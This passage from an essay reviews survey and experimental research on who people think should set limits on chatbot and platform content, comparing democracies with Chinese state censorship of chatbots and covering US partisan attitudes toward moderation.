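The word "responsibility" makes these answers harder to interpret because it can mean either the authority to set a rule or the duty to deal with a problem. Someone who thinks Facebook should fix the problems it causes might choose "platform" without believing that Facebook has any special right to decide what people may post. Other answers from the same respondents give this reading some support. Clear majorities in every country wanted platforms held responsible for false information that users post, which suggests that most respondents did not want companies left alone.

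### Who should regulate AI?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In December 2025, they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between proposals for regulating AI that varied in whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms developed the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, policing and war, but not what a chatbot may write.

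The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. A negative number in the first column means that people preferred technology firms. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Country | Government instead of firms | Safety instead of innovation |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.5 | (1.3) |
| Germany | 5.7 | 21.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.2 | 22.2 |
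| United States | 2.8 | 16.8 |
| India | (1.6) | (3.0) |
| Brazil | −2.6 | 9.3 |
| South Africa | (−3.0) | 14.2 |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens tend to prefer public governance to self-regulation. The preference averages 2.9 points across all seven countries, but only 1.6 points without China. Except in China, most people evidently care far more about what the rules are for than about who writes them.

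The preference for government was also weaker at first. Respondents considered the three areas in random order, and the preference was 4.0 points stronger in the second area and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. Given the overall average, this implies that people favoured government by only about half a point in the first area. They may have needed practice to notice the feature, or had no firm view until the survey prompted one.

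People with more trust in their government favoured government rules more strongly, and those with more trust in technology companies favoured them less. But even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred that the government set the rules. In China, fear of answering honestly may also inflate the stated preference for government rules.

### Do the two surveys disagree?

The headline findings conflict, but the two surveys' results are fairly similar in the countries they both cover. The majorities in favour of companies concern social media and similar services. On generative AI, the Reuters Institute found that government leads in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, and Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for government in the same three countries. Respondents in Brazil, the only other country in both surveys, lean towards firms in Lundgren and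 Tallberg's conjoint experiment, and the Reuters Institute does not list Brazil among the countries where government leads on AI.

Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore between views on social media and views on AI. The choice of countries also contributes, because China had the strongest preference for government setting the restrictions in the conjoint experiment, while the Reuters Institute survey covered only democracies.

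The questions also differ, since one is about who should be responsible for what content is allowed and the other is about who should develop regulation. "Regulating AI" might make people think of limits on police use of facial recognition, which only a government can credibly impose. Deciding what may be said is a different power. A British voter could want Parliament to restrict police cameras without wanting ministers to decide what a chatbot may write about them.

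People's preference for government over firms varied even among the three areas in the conjoint experiment. It was 4.6 points for policing, 3.4 points for war, and an insignificant 0.6 points for the workplace. We can't infer from these figures what people would want for political speech, which is often about the government.

Both surveys also made respondents choose between the state and companies. Many people choose neither alone when they have other options. In the Future of Free Speech survey, joint regulation was the most popular answer almost everywhere. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The options included the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

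The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a specific arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Earlier in the survey, 78 percent had rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale, so few of the people who chose "none of the above" can have meant that nobody should be in charge.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a lack of opinion. It could equally express distrust of everyone on the list, so a company should hesitate before assuming that these respondents simply have no opinion. The question was about operating powerful systems, not deciding what they may write, but the answers show that a large part of the American public has no favourite candidate for control over AI.

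### May a state ban dangerous instructions but not political bias?

Whether a state can legitimately restrict chatbots is a separate question. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown compares two imaginary laws. The first bans the sale of chatbots that fail safety benchmarks, for example because they give detailed instructions for building weapons. The second bans the sale of any chatbot unless its developer can show that it is politically unbiased and reflects diverse viewpoints on controversial issues.

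A law against giving weapon instructions seems easier to accept than a law against political bias. Weapon instructions can help someone kill people who never used the chatbot, and few users lose anything by not having them. A law against political bias lets officials decide what counts as balanced, including in arguments about the government itself.

Brown looks for the difference in the right to free expression, which requires asking whose right either law could violate. It is doubtful that chatbots have such a right, since many philosophers think that only conscious beings can have moral rights. Developers have a better claim to it, at least in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about Texas and Florida laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to other people's posts.

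Brown thinks training a chatbot is at least as expressive as that, but doubts the Court's reasoning. On the standard account, conduct is expressive only if it is meant to convey a message that an audience would recognise. A user who reads "I can't help with that" may not recognise any message from the company.

Neither law stops users from asking anything, but freedom of expression is often taken to include a right to seek and receive information, as it does in the European Convention on Human Rights. If this right requires the state not to interfere, both laws violate it, because they prevent people from getting answers they want. If it requires the state to help citizens become well informed, neither law necessarily violates it, and the state might even have a duty to pass them.

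So the right to information doesn't distinguish the two laws on either reading. Any difference has to come from the justification for limiting that right. Brown suggests that safety laws may be justified because other weighty interests are at stake. That seems correct, but it doesn't show that every safety law is acceptable.

"Safety" is too broad a term. Brown's own safety law also applies to "dangerous conspiracy theories", and somebody has to decide which theories qualify. A government with an interest in the answer could easily have applied the label to the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. A ministry could also ban protest flyers on the grounds that they endanger protesters.

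There is also a case for Brown's bias law. Unlike a ban on instructions, which removes information, a duty to present several viewpoints adds it. Someone who asks about gun control and gets both sides has lost little, and the Americans in Stray and colleagues' experiment liked such answers. But the law bans a chatbot entirely if it doesn't comply, so a user who wants an openly socialist or conservative assistant could not buy one. A law that only required a neutral option would be easier to defend.

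Physical harm also separates the laws less clearly than it first appears to. One of the democratic interests Brown discusses is each citizen's interest in other citizens being well informed, so that they don't support harmful or unjust policies. A biased chatbot with millions of users could damage that interest, although the damage would be slower and harder to trace than a poisoning.

A state has a stronger case for a restriction if officials can apply it without judging political ideas. Two chemists who vote for different parties can agree on whether a set of instructions would produce a nerve agent, but they may well disagree about whether an answer on abortion is balanced. A reasonable test is whether a person would still accept the law if their political opponents enforced it. A ban on nerve agent recipes passes easily. Bans on political bias and on dangerous conspiracy theories both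 fail, even though the second is called a safety law.

This argument is about normative legitimacy, and users may judge restrictions differently. A conjoint experiment could test this by varying both who sets the rule (a government or a company) and what it restricts (content about a nerve agent, a conspiracy theory or criticism of a president). If the argument matches people's intuitions, they should find a restriction on nerve agent content only slightly less acceptable when a government sets it, but a restriction on criticism of a president much less acceptable.

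### Would users rather set the limits themselves?

Another option is to let each user decide. In *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, Jhaver and Zhang (2023) surveyed 984 American adults about social media in November 2022. They asked whether people would prefer to have a certain kind of content removed for everyone or to have a setting that lets each user choose how much of it to filter out, from none to a lot.

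Slightly more than half of respondents preferred a personal filter setting: 52.4 percent for hate speech, 52.0 percent for violent content and 55.3 percent for sexually explicit content. Given the sample size, the first two figures are too close to half to count as majorities. The figures also overstate the demand for personal control, because people who wanted no moderation at all could only choose the setting and leave the filter off.

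When people didn't have to choose between platform removal and personal settings, most supported both. About 73 percent at least somewhat agreed that platforms should take down hate speech, and 70 percent that platforms should offer personal settings for it. This suggests that many users see personal settings as an addition to the platform's rules, not a replacement for them.

People who preferred removal for everyone tended to think the content strongly influenced others. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated the influence of hate speech at 5.28 on other people and 3.89 on themselves, a gap psychologists call the third-person effect. Each additional point of perceived influence on others lowered the odds of choosing personal settings for hate speech by about a quarter. Strong supporters of free speech had 2.7 times the odds of choosing those settings.

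For chatbots, the third-person effect probably makes user-set limits acceptable for only some content. A filter on a social media feed affects only what its owner sees, but a chatbot setting affects output that the user can send to other people. An adult who turns on crude jokes may offend nobody, but a setting for weapon instructions would let the most dangerous users choose their own limits. Fake images of politicians are closer to weapon instructions, since their whole effect is on other people.

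Where settings do make sense, they have an advantage over a panel of experts because a user who chooses the limit will usually agree with the outcome. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agreement with the outcome had a larger effect than any change in who decided. The company still keeps much of the power. It decides which settings exist and what the default is. As Jhaver and Zhang note for social media, it also decides what falls into each category, so someone who turns off "hate speech" is still accepting the company's definition of it.

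### Can the public help write the rules?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all asked members of the public how chatbots should behave. Anthropic's 2023 exercise came closest to letting them write the rules. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, voted on proposed rules or added their own on Polis, a platform for mapping opinion in large groups.

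Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of written principles. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that public input produced 75 principles, which Anthropic compared with its existing 58. Researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own to compare them. The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner, argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that written principles make democratic oversight easier because people can understand the rules and contribute to them. This is a fair point, since few people could comment usefully on millions of training examples.

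OpenAI asked people to react to rules it had already written. It first ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. The public influenced real rules, but OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on.

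Meta's Community Forum on chatbots, also in 2023, emphasized discussion more. It was a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people give their opinions, read balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then give their opinions again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the answers of the forum's 393 American participants. The 34 proposals covered topics such as how human a chatbot should seem, which perspectives it should offer, whether it should give sources, and how far it should adapt to each user.

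These exercises show what people want from chatbots, how far they agree with existing rules and how discussion changes their minds. They don't show whether public input makes anyone more willing to accept a refusal. A person can agree with every line of the Model Spec and still think that OpenAI has no right to set rules for the whole world. A simple experiment could test whether public input increases perceived legitimacy. Researchers would show two groups the same refusal, tell only one group that a representative panel of the public wrote the rule, and ask both whether the company was entitled to apply it.

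The social media experiments suggest that a panel's design would matter. Participants had little respect for a handful of randomly selected users, but they rated a larger, representative jury as highly as experts when its members were informed and could discuss the case. Meta's format looks most like that jury. Having 1,000 participants, as the other exercises did, would impress people less than one might expect, since Martel and colleagues found no benefit from using more than 30.

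Deliberation might also bring people closer to agreement on the rules. In the polls that Hewitt and colleagues examined, discussion slightly reduced the spread of opinion, but only among participants. Nearly all of a chatbot's users will never sit on a panel. They will judge the rule by its outcome and, if they hear about the panel, by whether it included people like them. A user in Thailand, for example, has little reason to accept a rule about the Thai king from a panel of Americans.

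## How do people living under state censorship judge it?

In China, the state sets the political limits on what a chatbot may write, and companies have to enforce them. Users can't vote for a party that would change the rules, and they may not feel free to complain. Some studies find that people resent censorship once they notice it, while others find that people accept it as a normal part of the internet. Most of this research is about social media or digital control in general, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy.

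### What the law requires

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the duties they impose. A chatbot must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Providers must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. Before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator recorded 238 such filings in 2024.

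Companies have to work out for themselves which answers break these rules. A company risks a fine or closure if it lets a forbidden answer through, but mainly risks annoying a customer if it blocks a harmless one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, expect this imbalance to make companies restrict more than the state's priorities would suggest. So even a user who accepts the law can't tell whether a particular refusal comes from the law or from the company's caution.

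The regulator enforces political rules alongside rules that many people would support anyway. In its report on a 2025 campaign against AI abuse, it credited companies with blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately. A parent who is glad that pornography is blocked may not think much about the blocking of political content.

### Refusals and wrong answers

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, testing some models in 2023 and others in 2025. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports on China, Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that censors had removed posts about from social media. They asked most models every question in 100 separate conversations.

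When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models, which were all versions of GPT or Llama, refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

Accuracy differed less clearly. Pan and Xu called a response completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct answer. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses and 8 percent of BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. But refusals evidently don't count as inaccurate, since BaiChuan refused far more than 8 percent of the questions. If the rates are shares of all responses, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan gave and about a third of those DeepSeek gave were completely inaccurate.

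In some wrong answers, models disputed the premise of the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him as a democracy activist. In others, models avoided the question. One answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully. In a few, models made things up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That could be an ordinary error by a model whose training data contained little about Liu, although censorship could be the reason it contained so little.

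All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger, so language doesn't explain most of it. The Chinese models also refused far fewer of the 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against technical weakness as the main cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Measures took effect, refused least. The law may explain this, but so may ChatGLM's academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

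Liu and colleagues tested newer models with requests about lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. These models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government. A citizen who wants help organising a petition in favour of a government policy may therefore get the same refusal as a dissident.

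When users wrote in Chinese, the Chinese models also relied less on open refusals and more on deflections. The coding of the Chinese answers is preliminary, but if the result holds, the people the law is meant for are less likely than English speakers to be told directly that a request is off limits.

### What users see on the screen

Pan and Xu queried the models through developer interfaces, which don't show what happens in a consumer app. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) used five chatbot websites as an ordinary user would. In March 2025, they typed 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each one five times. They recorded the screen and the data each service sent to the browser.

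The study examined overt blocking, in which a filter outside the model stops the exchange. The table shows the percentage of the 80 questions that each service blocked at least once, and one way it blocked them.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | What the user may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74 | 76 | Most of the answer is missing, sometimes all but a word or two |
| Kimi | 46 | 49 | An answer appears briefly and gives way to an error message |
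| DeepSeek | 35 | 38 | A message that looks like an ordinary refusal |
| Qwen | 20 | 30 | A warning about inappropriate content |
| Doubao | 4 | 6 | An apology and a pop-up that suggests changing the subject |

Doubao's low figures don't show that it answers freely, because its model can refuse or deflect without any help from a filter.

Some of the blocking had little to do with dissent. When asked in English who the leader of China is, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the service replaced the answer with a message about a connection problem and inappropriate content. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, the model refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

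Filters that check the answer were inconsistent, unlike the very consistent filters that check the question. Ablove and colleagues found 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it blocked the answer all five times in only 29 of them. Someone who asks again may get the answer, which makes the first failure look more like a glitch than a rule.

### Can users judge a restriction they don't notice?

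Users can't accept or reject a restriction they don't notice, as with partial compliance. For example, someone who asks a model about Liu Xiaobo and gets an answer about a Japanese scientist has no reason to think the answer was censored.

Chatbots make some restrictions unusually hard to notice. When a platform deletes a post, other people may have seen it and can point out that it is gone. Liu and colleagues observe that only the person who gets a refusal sees it. Pan and Xu add that a chatbot usually gives some kind of reply, such as an apology or a false statement, whereas older forms of censorship leave a blocked page. They expect this to affect mostly people who know little about politics. An uninformed user who asks about a dissident wants to know the answer and can't tell when it is wrong, while an informed user may only be testing the chatbot.

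The services that Ablove and colleagues tested sometimes displayed an answer and then removed it. This shows the user that the model generated an answer and something else removed it, which an ordinary refusal doesn't reveal. The filter may protect the company from the regulator but draw the user's attention to the censorship.

### When awareness of censorship backfires

Experiments in China suggest that noticing censorship can damage people's opinion of the government. Wong and Liang (2021) ran an online survey experiment there and found that awareness of censorship made people significantly less willing to seek help from the government. They argue that people take censorship as a sign that the government can't solve the problem it is hiding. If a chatbot refuses to answer a question about unsafe food, for example, the user may conclude that the food is less safe than they thought.

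Participants also found a news story more credible when they believed that the state had censored it. This could mean that people take censorship as a sign that a story is true. It could also mean that people who already find a story credible are more inclined to suspect that the state censored it, since the state would have less reason to suppress an obvious falsehood.

Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing* reports a larger experiment that looked at emotions as well as opinions. In June and July 2023, 4,507 people in mainland China read a story about the daily life of a fictional character called Xiao Zhang. One version mentioned neither surveillance nor censorship. The other eight included one or both, directed either at the public in general or at Xiao Zhang personally. Participants then imagined themselves in Xiao Zhang's place and rated their feelings and how much they accepted and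 supported the situation. They also gave their opinion of the government's real digital practices.

Positive feelings, such as happiness and security, fell in all eight groups. Negative feelings, such as anger and fear, rose significantly in only three, and in each of those the state was watching Xiao Zhang personally. Censorship alone reduced positive feelings without significantly increasing negative ones. Guo and Kostka estimate that the loss of positive feelings accounted for 40 to 80 percent of the effect on people's attitudes, and the rise in negative feelings for only 3 to 10 percent. If chatbot censorship works similarly, it would reduce goodwill toward the state more than it would provoke open anger.

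Attitudes towards Xiao Zhang's situation worsened in every group that read about surveillance or censorship. Attitudes towards the government's real practices changed much less, and most changes were not statistically significant. Guo and Kostka suggest that people either hid their real opinions or rationalised what the government does.

A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the groups rated different situations, since only some versions of Xiao Zhang's situation included any control. The result shows that people would rather not live under surveillance and censorship, but not that they changed their minds about the surveillance and censorship they already live under. The question about real practices was identical for everyone, so it is a better test of whether awareness causes a backlash, and the answers to it give only weak evidence of one.

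Reactions were strongest among people in their late twenties to mid-thirties, the better educated, frequent readers of foreign news and those who had been abroad. The sample contained many such people, so the average Chinese chatbot user may well react less strongly than the average participant did. According to Guo and Kostka's *Appendices for Knowing is Disturbing*, 62 percent of participants had at least an undergraduate education, compared with 18 percent of the population, and 37 percent had overseas experience. Communist Party members were also overrepresented, at a quarter of participants compared with 7 percent of the population, but reactions varied little with membership.

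### How censorship comes to seem normal

The main challenge to the backlash account comes from political scientist Tony Zirui Yang's *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes* (2024), which argues that the Chinese public may see online censorship as a normal part of running the internet rather than as repression. One reason is that censors remove so much content unrelated to politically threatening topics. Most of the roughly 28 million censored social media posts that Yang analysed were of this kind.

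Yang then tested the theory in two survey experiments in China. According to *Censoring the Small Stuff*, a summary of Yang's 2025 article, some participants saw political posts that censors had removed, and others saw a mixture of political and non-political removed posts. Those who saw the mixture expressed more support for censorship and for the regime.

This doesn't contradict Wong and Liang's result, because Yang compared two kinds of censorship rather than comparing censorship with none. Learning about any censorship could lower people's opinion of the government, and learning that it also covers trivial material could make the drop smaller.

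Normalisation could work similarly with chatbots. If a Chinese chatbot refuses questions about the Great Wall as well as questions about dissidents, its refusals about dissidents may look less political. An overcautious company could thus make censorship more acceptable without intending to. This is speculation, and the effect might not occur among users who know that another chatbot answers the same harmless question.

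People may also support censorship because they have taken part in it. *How Citizen Reporting Makes Censorship Popular in China*, which summarises another of Yang's 2025 articles, describes a survey in which more than half of respondents said they had reported online content for removal. Those who had were more supportive of censorship. Supporters may just report more, so Yang also ran an experiment with simulated social media pages. Participants encouraged to report posts became significantly more supportive of the censorship apparatus than the others.

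Chatbot users have no equivalent role, because there are no other people's posts for them to report. They encounter the restrictions only when a chatbot refuses their own questions. If Yang is right, this removes one source of support for the restrictions, because users don't get the feeling that the system serves them, as people do when they report an offensive post.

Whether censorship is open or hidden is also linked to how users judge it. *User Experiences of Censorship in China* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference paper by Wenqing Cheng, who ran focus groups and surveyed some 780 users of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Open notices of censorship were associated with more trust in the platform's algorithms, which was in turn associated with more support for censorship. Shadowbanning, in which a platform quietly hides a user's posts, was associated with less trust. Cheng concludes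 that notices help to legitimise censorship, while hidden censorship backfires once users discover it.

The survey measured attitudes only once, so it can't show that notices cause trust. People who already trust the platform may be more likely to see a notice as fair. But the result is consistent with the experiments in which Americans found an explained refusal more appropriate than an unexplained one. It also helps explain why awareness of censorship provokes people only some of the time. With a notice, the removal looks like an ordinary application of a rule, whereas someone who discovers a hidden ban also learns that the platform was deceiving them. By this logic, deflection is the riskiest form of restriction for a chatbot, because users who discover it will react badly, even though those who miss it won't react at all.

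Strong reactions to censorship can fade as people get used to it. In Guo and Kostka's interviews, one person recalled being furious at first and compared censorship to being choked, but the anger seems to have faded over the years. Another considered it a local custom, reasoning that every region has things one can't say. A third recalled feeling indignant and confused on first seeing an error page, and trying hard to find a way around it. Guo and Kostka also cite research in which suddenly censoring material that had been available made people curious and sometimes led them to circumvent the censorship.

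### Do people want what they are missing?

People who accept censorship may support it, or may not care enough about the missing information to have a view. In one experiment, students in China received a good tool for reaching the uncensored internet, but few of them used it. Cost can't have been the main obstacle. More plausibly, the students didn't know what they might find and already had plenty to read.

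This indifference is a weak basis for legitimacy because it may fade once people see the missing information. Guo and Kostka cite research in which Chinese citizens who read uncensored material became more critical of the government and its performance. Low demand for such material is therefore poor evidence of how people would judge the restriction if they knew what it hid.

For Russia and Turkey, the closest evidence concerns digital government systems, not online censorship. In *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) described to Russians a system that would make the bureaucracy more efficient but also have some power to punish people. Among those who received no further information, 70.1 percent approved, compared with 80 percent in an earlier survey in China.

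Karpa and Rochlitz also ran experiments with 1,000 people each in Turkey, Estonia, Germany and the United States. According to Guo and Kostka's summary, support fell when people learned how a government might misuse such tools, both in the more authoritarian Russia and Turkey and in two democracies, Germany and the United States. The political system may affect whether people receive such information more than how they respond to it. In a country with a free press, journalists would report the misuse, but in Russia the researchers had to tell participants about it.

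That conclusion may not fully apply to censorship, because a tool that punishes people threatens them directly, while a censored answer only withholds information. Consistent with this, Guo and Kostka found that surveillance worsened attitudes more than censorship did.

### Choosing between Chinese and foreign chatbots

The most direct evidence of how Chinese chatbot users judge these restrictions comes from interviews with just 20 regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang report in *Which AI do you trust?* (Melbourne Asia Review) that 17 of them strongly preferred Chinese chatbots, such as Doubao and DeepSeek, to American ones.

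Few gave technical reasons. Several said they wanted their data to stay in China. One office worker said that if a Chinese company leaked her data, she could seek protection as a citizen, but if the data ended up in the United States, she wouldn't know whom to call. This is close to Tyler's idea of procedural justice, because she values having somewhere to complain. But she was talking about data, and she didn't say she could appeal a refusal.

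For others, the choice was partly about national identity. A high school teacher used Doubao to prepare lessons because it felt like supporting "our own team", even if ChatGPT performed equally well. People who feel this way may more readily forgive a restriction because it comes from their own side. The restriction might also bother them very little if they only want a lesson plan.

Some interviewees had noticed the political restrictions and disliked them. A lawyer said that when he asked Chinese chatbots about the government's shortcomings, he got only template answers that mentioned no real flaws, while ChatGPT offered several specific criticisms. A university student felt that Chinese AI sometimes hid things or gave official answers, and called this a kind of risk. Both had compared answers or were suspicious enough to look for omissions, which would be harder for someone who has only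 used a Chinese chatbot.

The same person could trust different chatbots for different purposes. A graduate student used DeepSeek because she feared that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But she used ChatGPT to complain about her university, because the Chinese government wouldn't learn what she had said. Qu and Wang distinguish trust in how a company handles data from trust in how complete and candid its answers are. For this student, though, even data safety depended on the topic, and she picked the chatbot from the country whose government was less likely to cause her trouble.

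Preferring Chinese chatbots therefore doesn't mean approving of their restrictions. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so some of the 17 may have chosen from the few options available, or come to like what they already used. Foreign models aren't always less restrictive either, as several can also refuse to write protest flyers against Xi Jinping. A sample of 20 people in one wealthy city can show what kinds of reasoning exist, but not how common they are.

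### Can survey answers be taken at face value?

People who criticise the government in a survey have to trust that their answers are anonymous. Political scientists use the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real opinion in public. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) provides experimental evidence of it from Kazakhstan, where a sense of being watched discouraged people from expressing political views. An online survey about censorship could easily be enough to make respondents feel watched.

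A list experiment measures a sensitive opinion without asking anyone to state it. One randomly chosen group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Participants say only how many they agree with. Suppose the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.15. The difference of 0.65 implies that 65 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which ones.

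Researchers used this method in two online surveys in China in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each. The table compares the answers to direct questions with the estimates from the lists.

| Statement | Agree when asked directly | Estimate from the lists |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% |
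| China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

Fear was also much more common than people reported when asked directly. In June, 64 percent said they wouldn't protest against the government, but only 8 percent of those, or about 5 percent of all respondents, gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent agreed that fear kept them from protesting.

Direct questions can make the less supportive group look more supportive. When asked outright, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say that they supported Xi. In the list experiment, Han support was about 20 percentage points higher than minority support. Minorities face more repression, so they have more reason to pretend. A survey that found unusually strong support for censorship in a repressed region could be misleading for the same reason.

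Estimates of concealment vary widely. A review of 21 studies found that people in authoritarian countries overstate their support for the regime by 14 points on average. In Russia, a list experiment put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, only 7 points below the figure from direct questioning. For China, Guo and Kostka cite estimates from 4 to 28 percent. An earlier list experiment there found no concealment, but it used statements that others could verify, such as attending a sports match every week, which protects participants less. The method also fails to protect anyone who agrees with every statement, since their answer reveals the sensitive opinion. Because some participants may distrust even a list, the estimates above are probably upper limits on real support.

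Another method measures how quickly people pair a word such as "government" with good or bad words, on the theory that speed reveals attitudes they wouldn't state. This method is less convincing in an authoritarian country. A person who has learned to praise the government automatically will quickly pair it with good words whether or not they like it. Someone who worries about online surveillance may also not feel anonymous while taking the test.

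None of these figures is about censorship, so it would be wrong to subtract 25 points from every survey that finds support for it. A person may feel safer criticising a chatbot's refusals than criticising Xi. Researchers could measure this by adding a statement such as "chatbots should avoid questions about national leaders" to a list and comparing the result with answers to a direct question.

People who hide their views distort estimates of support for censorship more than they distort comparisons between groups in an experiment. If both groups exaggerate their support by 20 points, the difference between them stays the same. The difference becomes misleading only if the experiment makes one group more cautious than the other. In Yang's experiments, this could have happened in either direction. Participants who saw only political examples may have felt that the subject was dangerous and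 overstated their support, in which case the true effect of normalisation is larger than it appears. But participants who saw that censors delete even harmless posts may also have been frightened, and some of their extra support would then be due to fear.

To check whether respondents were hiding their views, Guo and Kostka asked about both Xiao Zhang's situation and real life. Attitudes towards real government practices were 4.9 percent more positive than attitudes towards his situation, which the researchers interpret as moderate self-censorship. The difference measures only the extra caution people showed about real life, since those who feared the survey may also have been guarded about Xiao Zhang.

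In their interviews, two people said that surveillance cameras didn't bother them, one because being watched by cameras was no different from being watched by passers-by. These remarks may not show indifference. According to the appendices, both came from a handful of interviews that weren't audio-recorded, in which the interviewer noted evasive answers and tense, unnatural gestures.

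## How do party loyalties shape judgments in the United States?

Americans can criticise content restrictions openly, and they often divide along party lines when they do. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) describes three possible reasons. Partisans may disagree about which content is false (the fact gap), want to protect content that helps their own party (party promotion), or disagree about restriction itself, whatever the content (the preference gap). The paper's experiment was about social media, not chatbots.

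### Facts, favouritism or principle?

In the summer of 2021, 1,120 Democrats and Republicans each read two political headlines and learned that fact-checkers had found them false. One headline favored the participant's own party and the other the opposing party. A pro-Republican headline, for example, claimed that Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. The table shows the percentage of headlines that received each response.

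| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69 | 34 |
| I would report it as harmful | 49 | 27 |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29 | 65 |

Democrats showed some favouritism. They wanted to remove 75 percent of the headlines that suited Republicans but 64 percent of those that suited their own party. Republicans wanted to remove 34 percent of each kind.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed much more about whether to remove the headlines. Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want the false pro-Democratic headlines removed, even though those headlines attacked Republican politicians. Party promotion can't explain this, because it would make Republicans more likely than Democrats to want them removed.

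Disagreement about facts cannot explain most of the partisan difference either. Participants rated a fifth of the false headlines as accurate, and members of both parties were more likely to believe the ones that suited them. Appel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses from people who considered the headline inaccurate. In this group, Republicans were still half as likely as Democrats to want the headline removed and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship.

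The researchers estimate that 62 percent of the effect of Democrats' favouritism on removal came from their greater belief in headlines that suited them. The remaining favouritism, which doesn't depend on belief, is about 4 percentage points, compared with a 35-point gap between the parties.

The experiment doesn't show why Republicans object more to removal. They may value free speech more, or they may have adopted the position of their party's politicians. Appel and colleagues cite research from 2009 in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech, which suggests that the difference between the parties can change, at least partly. They also note that false content favouring Republicans is more common on social media. Republicans may therefore have learned to expect that removal will usually affect their side, which would partly explain their general objection to it.

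The preference gap may be narrower for chatbots. A model that declines to write a false headline doesn't delete anyone's post. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's American survey, supporting the Democrats made a significant difference only to views on aspirational portrayals.

### Does support depend on who is in power?

Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) shows how quickly partisan views can change. Pew surveyed 5,123 Americans in February and March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. The table gives the percentage who wanted restrictions even if these limited freedom of information. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

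| | Democrats, 2023 | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2023 | Republicans, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government restricts false information | 70 | 58 | 39 | 43 |
| Companies restrict false information | 81 | 73 | about 47 | 47 |
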